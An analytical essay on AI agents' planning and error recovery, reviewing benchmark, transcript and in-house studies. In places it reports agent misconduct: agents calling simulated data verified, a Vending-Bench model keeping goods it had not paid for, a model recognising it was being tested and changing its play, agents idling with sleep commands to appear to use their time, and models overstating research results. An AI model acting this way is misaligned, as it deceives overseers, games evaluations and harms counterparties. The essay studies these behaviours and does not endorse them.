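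Software tasks are much longer than anything in these results. The planned rhyme was seven words ahead and the chess moves were seven moves ahead, while some agents' runs exceed 20 million tokens. An agent working for hours couldn't sensibly keep every step in its activations, but it can write down a plan, reread it later and use its short internal look-ahead to choose the next few actions. This seems to matter a lot, since the same model scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning. So a short internal look-ahead doesn't limit how far an agent can plan, but it doesn't show that the agent plans over hours.

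An equivalent experiment in the online shop would start just after the agent had decided to use payment numbers. Researchers would find the activations that represent this decision and replace them with ones for a different repair, such as checking for duplicates once a day and refunding them. They would also have to edit the agent's written notes, or it might read its old plan and return to it. If the agent then skipped the change to the database, its original decision would have been controlling steps that a human would need hours of work to reach.

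## What agents' transcripts show about subgoals and recovery from errors

A transcript is the full record of an agent's actions, observations and written reasoning in one attempt. It can show whether the agent dropped a subgoal or noticed a failed step, even when the attempt lasts for hours. Researchers have mostly used transcripts to count failures by cause, and these counts are easy to misread.

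### Fewer repeated errors, more early exits

Kwa and colleagues randomly sampled failed runs, 31 by GPT-4 (the November 2023 version) and 32 by o1, and labeled each run with a single cause of failure.

| Cause of failure | What the agent did | GPT-4 | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor planning or tool choice | Made a plan that looked unworkable, or picked tools that could not do the job | 4 (13%) | 6 (19%) |
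| Wrong mental maths or reasoning | Made a mistake in calculation or logic at a crucial step | 6 (19%) | 7 (22%) |
| Giving up too early | Stopped midway and submitted a nonsensical or unchecked answer | 8 (26%) | 16 (50%) |
| Repeating failed actions | Kept doing something that made no progress, without trying another approach | 12 (39%) | 2 (6%) |
| Other | – | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |

Both models are old, and o1's time horizon was only about 39 minutes. The fall in repeated actions is too large to be due to chance, and Kwa and colleagues take it as evidence that models had become better at adapting to mistakes. However, only o1 ran in the scaffold that scores six possible commands before each action, which may have filtered out some repeats.

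The table doesn't show that planning got worse. The percentages are shares of failures, and o1 succeeded on more of the easy tasks, so the ones it failed were harder. If GPT-4 failed 70 tasks out of 100 and o1 failed 50, poor planning would have caused about nine failures for each. The shares also add up to 100%, so when one cause nearly disappears, the shares of the others grow. Excluding failures from repeated actions, poor planning accounts for 4 of GPT-4's 19 remaining failures (21%) and 6 of o1's 30 (20%).

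The result also depends on what counts as planning. Agents that gave up early often submitted an answer before checking all the code or information they needed, which could mean that they had dropped a subgoal. If all these runs count as planning failures, such failures make up 39% of GPT-4's failed runs and 69% of o1's.

Some weak planning also appeared outside the failed runs. In one task, agents had a document explaining how to use a programming interface, but even those that succeeded typically guessed first and read the document only after an error. In another, agents had to open a file with an unknown text encoding and tried one encoding after another. None ran the standard command that identifies the encoding, which an agent might have thought of if it had considered how to find the missing information.

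### Errors that enter early and go unchallenged

Larger studies have since traced how failures develop during a run, although most cover models from 2025. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,794 runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked them against the full transcripts.

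The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The error that in hindsight determined the failure came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without an error message, and the agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder. It found out at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository.

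The decisive errors had these main causes:

- In 31% of failures, the agent acted on an unverified assumption.
- In 24%, it lacked some knowledge of the subject or the tools.
- In 15%, it ignored or forgot a requirement in the instructions.
- In 9%, it chose a reasonable strategy but failed to carry it out correctly.

The 9% figure is evidence that agents don't fail mostly through slips in execution. It doesn't show that they fail mostly through bad planning, because the agent in the wrong folder had a sensible plan for the situation it believed it was in. Forgetting a requirement is closer to losing track of a subgoal. The study labels only the errors that ended in failure, so slips may also be a far larger share of all errors, with agents correcting most of them.

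*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found a similar pattern in 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In the median run, the error occurred 18% of the way through. The most common errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%). In 85 runs, the error spread from one part of the system to another, typically from one agent's beliefs into a message to a second agent and then into an action.

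In 72% of these runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agents acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents responded to a problem, they usually retried or made a new plan, but no response fully removed the mistake. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the problem came back in another form. An agent in the online shop would do this if it added workers and then a lock without considering whether a slow reply should trigger a second payment.

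A language model labelled the runs in this study, and no human checked its labels. But in 59% of the runs that allowed a comparison, it placed the error within one step of where earlier human annotators had placed the decisive mistake. The sample also contains only failures, so we can't tell from it whether ignoring evidence caused them. The Terminal-Bench study included both successful and failed runs, and error signals appeared in similar shares of each (74% and 72%). Among the runs with signals, agents responded to at least one in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones.

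*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also assesses which safeguards could have caught each error. An independent checker that reads the ignored evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the failures, a list of requirements fixed at the start in 67%, and re-checking beliefs against the environment in 43%. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the problem was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. These are judgments about transcripts, and nobody has rerun the agents with the safeguards in place.

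The paper's main example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching for Turner, sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. The agent kept the same subgoal throughout, but it never checked whether Turner had received the question. Checking would have given it a reason to change course.

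### How often agents recover

Errors are also common in successful runs. In the Terminal-Bench study, agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the runs that succeeded. The AI company Snorkel AI examined about 4,000 errors by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* reports an average of 2.09 errors per passed task and 2.71 per failed task. Agents recovered from 95% of their errors in the passed tasks. That rate is high partly by definition, since an agent can hardly pass a task while a serious error remains, but the similar error counts suggest that repairing mistakes matters more than avoiding them.

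We need to compare models on the same kind of work to see whether recovery has improved. For *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. Agents resolved 55% of the errors on desktop tasks without outside help, but only 33% of those on web tasks, which a different agent performed. The table gives the desktop results, with errors per run calculated from the study's totals.

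| Model | Errors per run | Share resolved | Unresolved errors per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.9 | 46% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 66% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.8 | 61% | 0.31 |

Unresolved errors fell to a third between the two Claude models. Fewer errors account for a factor of about 1.9, and better recovery for about 1.6. The gap in recovery was just as large on tasks where all three models made errors, so it doesn't come from one model facing easier tasks. These changes would triple the time horizon under the simple recovery formula. METR's estimates for the two models also differ by a factor of two to three, but they cover software tasks, so the match may be a coincidence. The formula is also too strict here, because agents still completed 21% of the runs in which they resolved none of their errors.

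Not every resolved error shows planning. In 172 of the 725 resolved errors, Duan and colleagues found no sign that the agent had noticed its mistake. For example, an agent might flip between two product pages for several steps without learning anything new, then pick the right product. Error recovery requires noticing the failure, so only the other 553 cases, or 39% of all errors, clearly count as recovery.

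Agents that had recovered from an error resolved 76% of later errors of the same type in the same run, compared with 48% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the earlier repair. But an agent that has repaired an error once probably finds that type easy to repair, so it would do well on later ones even if it had learned nothing.

### Recovering from another agent's mistakes

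Researchers can control the starting point better by having agents take over runs that already contain errors. In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), the agent company Letta had GPT-4o-mini attempt Terminal-Bench tasks, kept the runs that failed, and asked stronger models to finish the work. The stronger models solved 11.2% of the tasks on average, compared with 26.3% from a clean start. Some of this drop may come from selection, since the test includes only tasks that GPT-4o-mini had failed.

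Comparing different starting points is more informative. Models did best when they inherited only the altered files. They did worse when they also received a summary of the earlier agent's actions, and worst when they received the full list of actions. These models did not benefit from knowing what had already failed, as a planner should. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors in the record lead to more errors.

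The models also ranked differently when they inherited failed work. Claude 4 Sonnet came first from a clean start, with 34.8%, but third at recovery. GPT-5 came first at recovery, though it scored only 20.2% from a clean start. Recovery therefore seems partly separate from general skill at the tasks, and two agents with the same time horizon could differ considerably in how well they recover. All these models are now more than a year old.

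### Keeping a goal over a long run

An agent can also fail without any obvious mistake, by gradually replacing its goal with another. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a simulated investment fund. The agent had instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging it to cut emissions. The study measured drift by how much of the budget the agent held in stocks that served the wrong goal.

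GPT-4o-mini drifted from its original goal, but seven newer models and model variants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The team then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, so models that resisted pressure from the start could not always correct a run that had already gone wrong.

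Another version tested subgoal maintenance directly. The agent had to reduce emissions past a stated threshold, then switch to maximising profit. Newer models recognised when to switch, but most didn't follow the active goal perfectly either before or after. In the hardest test, they took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had pursued the intermediate goal for 32 steps, and continued it for ten more. Most put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the low-emission ones left over from the earlier goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within the ten steps.

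Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the profit goal consistently once the instructions stated that its budget included the stocks it already held.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two problems that a single drift score can hide. The goal may be missing from the model's current context, or present but not connected to the things it concerns. The unsold stocks look more like the second problem, since the models could state the right goal. Reminding an agent of its goal should help if the goal is missing, but may do little if the agent fails to apply it to something it did earlier.

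Thirty steps is short compared with a run of Vending-Bench, which simulates a vending-machine business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reports that every model had some runs that broke down, with agents misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or getting stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to when the run's record became too long for the model to read at once, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

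Current models do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. An agent that kept forgetting its orders would be unlikely to earn that much. The final balance also depends on much more than keeping a goal. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it hadn't paid for.

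A low balance is just as ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest current models, came only 12th, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It had recognised the test and remembered details of the Vending-Bench paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap and placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices. An agent that suspects a trap may have a good reason to buy cautiously, so this result is weak evidence of whether the model can keep pursuing a goal for a year.

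In *MerchantBench*, a simulated online shop that also runs for 365 days, the best of eight models ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. The simulation delays the results of many decisions, so agents have to track individual orders and return to earlier choices. This comes closer to testing whether agents can maintain subgoals, but final net assets again depend on business skill as well.

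An agent can score well on profit by doing very little. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a contest in which three current models ran businesses with real money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with no sales and an average loss of $89 per business.

### Forecasting and filling time

An agent with a plan might be able to predict how long its work will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, mainly with Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The agents mostly overestimated their runtimes, whereas people tend to underestimate how long they will take, an error known as the planning fallacy.

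Agents may base their forecasts on how long people take, since the working times in their training texts are mostly human. Agents are usually several times faster, so these forecasts would be too long even if agents planned no more cautiously than people. An agent could also have an excellent plan and still not know how quickly it carries out the steps.

Agents in the benchmark were also asked to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable less than twice as long. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, except on open-ended tasks with more to improve.

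However, an agent can keep to its time limit without using all of that time to work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's transcripts and found 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep. Those agents were tracking the time limit as a separate goal from the improvement it was meant to serve. Their hours of runtime therefore overstate how long they sustained planning.

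### Whose planning a transcript shows

A transcript records what the model and its scaffold did together. The survey *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) assigns decisions to the model and assigns memory, execution control and error recovery to the scaffold. A to-do list can keep a subgoal active after the model has lost track of it, a memory file can carry a decision into the next session, and an automatic test can reveal an error the model would have missed.

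Changing only the scaffold can greatly change how many tasks a model solves. In the Terminal-Bench study, GPT-5 solved 34% of the tasks in one scaffold and 45% in another, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 19% to 40%. If all the tasks were the same length, METR's formula with β = 0.86 would give a time horizon 1.7 times as long for GPT-5 and 3.4 times as long for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi K2 scored between 31% and 33% in all three scaffolds, so the effect also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues regard separating the effects of the model and the scaffold as one of the field's most important unsolved measurement problems.

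A better scaffold may just offer more convenient tools without supplying planning. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) isolated one way a scaffold affects recovery by varying how 13 open models received news of a failed tool call. The same feedback led to different next actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation. The team then built a system that restates the error in a new message and advises the model to retry, correct the call or stop. On one benchmark, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it made no measurable difference on another. Because the system recommends what kind of action to take, part of the recovery comes from the scaffold's diagnosis. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones may need less help.

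Sometimes the scaffold produces the final answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* scanned 58 failed runs in one public collection. In 25 of them, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs.

For keeping track of time, however, the model mattered more than the scaffold. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the scaffolds of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on 34 tasks, and Astra kept track of time much better than Fable in both.

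People also use written aids such as to-do lists when they plan, and few could manage a month-long project from memory. If using a list disqualified an agent as a planner, it would disqualify most people too. In *YC-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated start-up for a year but sees only the last 20 turns, so it has to write down anything it will need later, such as which clients are dishonest. Deciding what to record is part of planning, and agents that don't keep such notes repeat costly mistakes.

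The reply works when the agent writes and revises the list itself. Suppose the agent in the online shop lists its three changes, stops to deal with the older requests, then reads the list and returns to the third change. The agent made and used the plan, even though a file stored it. If the scaffold had divided the repair into three jobs, handed them over one at a time and run the tests after each, the agent could have finished just by doing each job well. Both arrangements might produce the same time horizon, which is a fair measure of what the whole system can do but not of how well the model plans.

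Interrupting the work could help to tell these cases apart. *ContinuityBench* stops agents at chosen points and has them resume the task with one of three levels of information about the earlier work, the lowest being none. In the online shop, researchers could interrupt the repair after the second change and delete the to-do list. If the agent then inspected the code and worked out that the order machine still had to send the payment number, it would have rebuilt the missing subgoal from the goal. If it could continue only with the list, researchers would next need to test whether it could have written that list itself.

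## Long tasks in real work and tasks without quick feedback

Software tasks usually give an agent quick feedback. The agent can make a change, run a test and try something else if the test fails. An agent that can check each step as it goes has much less need to plan ahead.

Foresight matters more when feedback comes only at the end of a job. Suppose a job involves ten decisions, each with four options, only one of which works. If a test shows at once whether an option works, an agent that guesses at random needs 25 tries on average, or 2.5 per decision. An agent that foresees the right option 90% of the time needs 12, about half as many. If the only test comes at the end and all ten decisions must be right, the guessing agent has less than a one in a million chance (1/4^10) of passing on its first attempt, while the agent with foresight has a 35% chance (0.9^10).

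In the online shop, the agent that raised the time limit relied on quick feedback, using each new problem to decide what to fix next. If double payments had shown up only in the monthly accounts, the longer limit might have looked like a success for weeks. The agent would have had to work out beforehand that no limit is long enough when network delays are unpredictable.

METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a matching difference in what agents can do inside AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. The examples are reimplementing a program, which can be checked by comparing outputs; finding security flaws, which can be checked by trying the attack; and making code faster, which can be checked by timing it. Agents were significantly weaker when the work required strategic judgment or anticipating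 what an adversary would do.

The recent speed-up in AI progress may also be limited to work that is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four capability measures and found strong evidence of faster progress in three, including METR's time horizon. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, which leaves little room for trial and correction. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. It also suggests that developers haven't trained models for such a restricted setting.

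Training makes all these comparisons hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score the outcome, so the tasks that let an agent correct itself as it works are also the ones it has practised most. Researchers could separate the effect of practice from the effect of feedback by giving an agent a familiar kind of software task but hiding the tests. The agent would do only slightly worse if practice had taught it good judgment, but much worse if it depends on trial and correction.

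### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues looked for this kind of weakness in METR's original data. They scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which are features that tend to make real work harder than benchmark tasks, with one point for each factor present. Some factors concern feedback, such as having no means of checking the work. Others make trial and error harder, such as scarce resources, irreversible mistakes or an environment that is hard to reset. Still others, such as coordinating with other people in real time, are less directly related to feedback.

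Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Kwa and colleagues report that each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate roughly 8% lower, and that messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not. However, agents improved at a similar pace on the messier and the less messy tasks.

These two results are consistent if messiness shortens the time horizon by a constant factor. For example, if agents' horizons are four times shorter on messy tasks and both horizons double every four months, agents reach any given task length eight months later on messy tasks. The trend on clean tasks would then be a fair estimate of how fast agents improve on messy tasks, but not of their current horizon on them.

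The tasks were not messy enough to give that view much support. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* makes this objection and therefore treats the lower success rates as only very weak evidence that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. The trend might hold for tasks that score 12, or it might break down once an agent can no longer check its work at all.

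The total score also doesn't show which factors lowered performance. An agent that fails because it can't undo a mistake may need more foresight, while one that fails because it has to coordinate in real time may just be too slow. To learn about planning from these data, researchers would have to analyze the factors that delay feedback or penalize wrong guesses separately from the rest.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

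METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score, and METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

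Designing an evaluation takes a lot of planning. The designer starts with what the researchers want to find out and works back to tasks that would reveal it. They have to predict whether strong models will find a shortcut, whether the scores will separate good models from bad ones, and whether the evaluation can be built in a reasonable time. They may not learn that a prediction was wrong until weeks later, after someone has built and run the evaluation.

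So the result is some evidence that models are poor at means-end reasoning when they can't test their ideas. But the models may also have failed because they didn't know which evaluations METR had already tried or what its staff currently needed, and a capable outsider would have the same problem. The result would be easier to interpret alongside a success rate for human designers, since researchers also abandon many of their own ideas. A count of useful designs also doesn't distinguish a design that needs another day's work from one that can't be fixed.

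The philosophy task provides less evidence about planning. Someone who scores an argument reads it and decides how good it is, without having to order steps or maintain a subgoal. An agent needs a similar ability when it must compare two approaches without trying them, so weak judgment could make its plans worse. But a model that judges philosophy poorly could still judge database designs well.

Right answers are also harder to define for some tasks. A program can check whether code runs, but the quality of a philosophical argument has to be judged against someone's opinion. If a group of experts sets the reference answer, a model that disagrees with them loses marks even if it has a good reason.

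### Research tasks delegated inside OpenAI

Companies that use agents in their own research can measure success on work that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, explains how the company does this, and a second report in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), brought the data up to date. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention:

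| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can use METR's formula to convert these figures into rough time horizons. If every task lay in the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes for the two bands), the 50% horizon would be about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It would then have doubled about every five months, compared with roughly every four on METR's benchmark. By this estimate, the horizon in real work is much shorter than on benchmarks but has grown almost as fast.

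The estimates depend on a classifier, an AI agent that examines records of the researchers' sessions and judges whether each task succeeded. Task length is also estimated, as the time a person would have taken. The September report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could distort the success rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The uncertain tasks probably also have the vaguest feedback, so the method may exclude much of the work that would test an agent's foresight.

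Success rates differed widely between kinds of work. According to EconoTimes, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Differences in feedback explain at most part of this gap. Someone monitoring a run sees a steady stream of numbers and can often respond to trouble in a standard way. But inference code is also fairly easy to test, because a developer can check whether its outputs are right and how quickly it produces them. Its parts constrain each other, as they did in the online shop, so the low rate may reflect harder planning, harder execution or both. Monitoring may also look like a longer task than it is, since a person can spend four hours watching a run and make only two or three decisions.

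Because of these differences, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose researchers delegate only these two kinds of work, and the success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the overall rate rises from 30% to 47%. OpenAI reports that monitoring of runs was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August, so something like this may have happened.

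Changes in the mix of tasks can also hide improvement. OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer work. As agents get better, people hand over jobs they would previously have done themselves, so the success rate within a band may barely change. Rerunning a fixed sample of the March requests with the October agents would avoid both problems.

### What the researchers kept for themselves

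An agent may succeed at a task while doing little of the planning. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. In some cases, the person may have corrected a slip or supplied a missing password. In others, they may have told the agent that it was solving the wrong problem. Only this last kind of intervention replaces the agent's planning, but all kinds are counted equally. The rate of unassisted success mostly avoids this problem, though it still includes work that someone else defined.

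OpenAI also sorted the text that agents produced into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up or stop. The company says it now has an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

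This division of labour doesn't prove that agents can't set a direction, since researchers may prefer to make those decisions themselves or be required to. The share of text is also a poor measure, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for the project takes thousands of lines. But the division of labour does limit what the success rates can show. When a researcher asks an agent to test whether a change speeds up training, the researcher has already chosen the goal and probably the main step towards it, so the agent plans only the rest.

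Heavy use of agents isn't good evidence of planning either. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that individual researchers spent up to $23,000 a day. An agent can be worth using even if it fails more often than it succeeds. If a task would take a researcher three hours and checking the agent's result takes ten minutes, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time saves over an hour per task on average. It saves time only because checking is quick, so researchers have a reason to delegate the tasks with the best feedback.

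### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that results from real work contradict the usual extrapolations from METR's data. He compares 80% horizons on benchmarks with those in real work. For benchmarks, he converts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score combining many benchmarks, into an equivalent METR horizon. For real work, he uses OpenAI's November data and the figures in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. With the models matched, the benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's.

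The gap is even wider when Naam uses the estimated benchmark frontier, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the figure for OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which implies 80% horizons in real work of about 12 and 9 minutes.

Extending the rough calculation above from OpenAI's success rates by task length gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These figures are very uncertain because both lie far below the task-length bands they come from, but they agree with Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown slowly. Agents now seem to complete much longer tasks about half the time, but they still don't seem dependable on short ones.

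One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. This objection has some merit, because the 26.7-hour horizon was converted from other benchmarks rather than measured directly. METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, at about 1 hour 10 minutes. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double roughly every month and a half. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 4.5 hours. That is still over 20 times the 12 minutes implied for OpenAI, so a better measure might make the gap much smaller without closing it.

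Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam uses. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare OpenAI and Google with the frontier as a whole, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which match the models on both sides. Hong (2026) also provides some independent evidence in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

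The objection about impossible tasks seems to me the most serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, because a file is missing, the request is unclear or the idea is wrong, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of real requests were impossible, whatever their length, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85) to succeed at 80% of all requests. Under METR's formula with β = 0.86, an agent reaches 94% on tasks 1/25 as long as its 50% horizon, and 80% on tasks 1/5 as long. The impossible requests would therefore make the 80% horizon five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only about a third shorter. If 20% of requests were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

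METR and OpenAI may also measure task length differently. METR mostly times newcomers to a project, and on METR's unpublished code they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a researcher who already knows the project would take, the same job would count as much shorter than it would at METR. Correcting for a 5- to 18-fold difference would reduce the ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

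Naam's claim that a benchmark horizon of many hours doesn't mean an agent can be left alone with any real job of that length is therefore well supported. The size and cause of the gap are much less certain. Poor foresight might explain much of it, but so might unclear requests, missing context and the way each side estimates human time.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by roughly a year and a half to two years at the growth rates METR has measured recently. Naam thinks the gap is widening, in which case the lag would keep growing.

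### Open-ended research

In open-ended research, the agent must choose its own approach. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

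These agents did have feedback, since each experiment showed how well an idea worked. But experiments cost money and the number of possible methods is enormous, so the agents could test only a small fraction of them and had to judge which ideas to try. The low scores suggest that the two models judged badly, although a good idea can also produce a disappointing result if the agent implements it poorly.

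Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task. This resembles giving an agent the right plan, and the result suggests that finding a direction was a large part of the difficulty and carrying it out was another part. However, the newer models were probably better at both, so knowing the method may not explain all of the improvement.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) separates the engineering from the research more clearly. Agents worked on two unpublished research questions and did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had originally studied the questions then rejected both results. The agents could evidently build and run what they had planned, so they more likely went wrong in choosing what to test or in interpreting the results than in execution.

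The models in Epoch AI's study misjudged their evidence when they overstated their results. This differs from planning badly, such as by picking an uninformative experiment, because an agent can run a good experiment and still draw too strong a conclusion from it. That mistake can still damage a longer project, because an agent that believes it has succeeded has no reason to change course.

Both studies are small, since the first covers one training method and the second covers two questions. Human researchers also fail at most of what they try. But the studies show that agents can manage the engineering in a research project and still produce research that specialists reject. A time horizon based on automatically scored tasks would measure the engineering but might not measure the quality of the research.

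## The planning that theories of agency require

An AI agent that does the engineering for a research project but picks the wrong experiment has still done some planning. Theories of agency differ on whether that makes it a planner. Some philosophers require only that a system has learned to take steps that bring a later benefit. Others require lasting commitments, or an inner state that works like a human intention. Others argue that no amount of planning is enough to make a machine an agent.

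### Planning as a matter of degree

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates a system on five dimensions instead of asking whether it is an agent. The dimensions are goal-directedness, autonomy (acting and learning without outside control), efficacy (changing the world directly), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). One system can score higher on planning and lower on autonomy than another, so there may be no answer to which is more of an agent.

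On this account, planning is the degree to which a system can make "decisions that are temporally dependent upon one another to achieve a goal", or predict far ahead, or both. The further ahead a system can plan, the higher it scores. Dung thinks planning adds to agency because it lets a system act on long-term goals instead of only responding to its current inputs.

To score at all, a system must have learned to seek some outcomes because they make a desired outcome possible later. Dung takes this idea, called learned sensitivity to instrumental value, from the philosopher Patrick Butlin. In the online shop, the change to the database is useful only because it makes the next change possible, since it prevents no double payments by itself.

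An agent that completes this repair probably meets the minimum, but the minimum is low. Dung accepts that reinforcement learning systems meet it, because their training favors actions that lead to the most reward over time. By that reasoning, an agent that changes the database first out of trained routine would also qualify. Dung puts the difference between routine and reasoning under goal-directedness. To score high there, a system must represent the outcomes of its actions and their value, and choose on that basis. The rats that kept pressing the lever after the food had lost its appeal lacked this kind of control. Whether agents reason from ends to means therefore depends partly on goal-directedness, which Dung's planning score doesn't measure.

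Above the minimum, the score depends on how far ahead a system looks, whereas METR's time horizon depends on how long a person would need to do the task. Suppose one agent chooses every command from the latest output, while another sets an order of work at step 5 and follows it until step 60. Both could have an eight-hour time horizon, but the second should score much higher on planning. METR's rule against separable tasks helps only a little, because an agent's decisions can depend on each other even if it never looks ahead, as with the agent that raised the shop's time limit.

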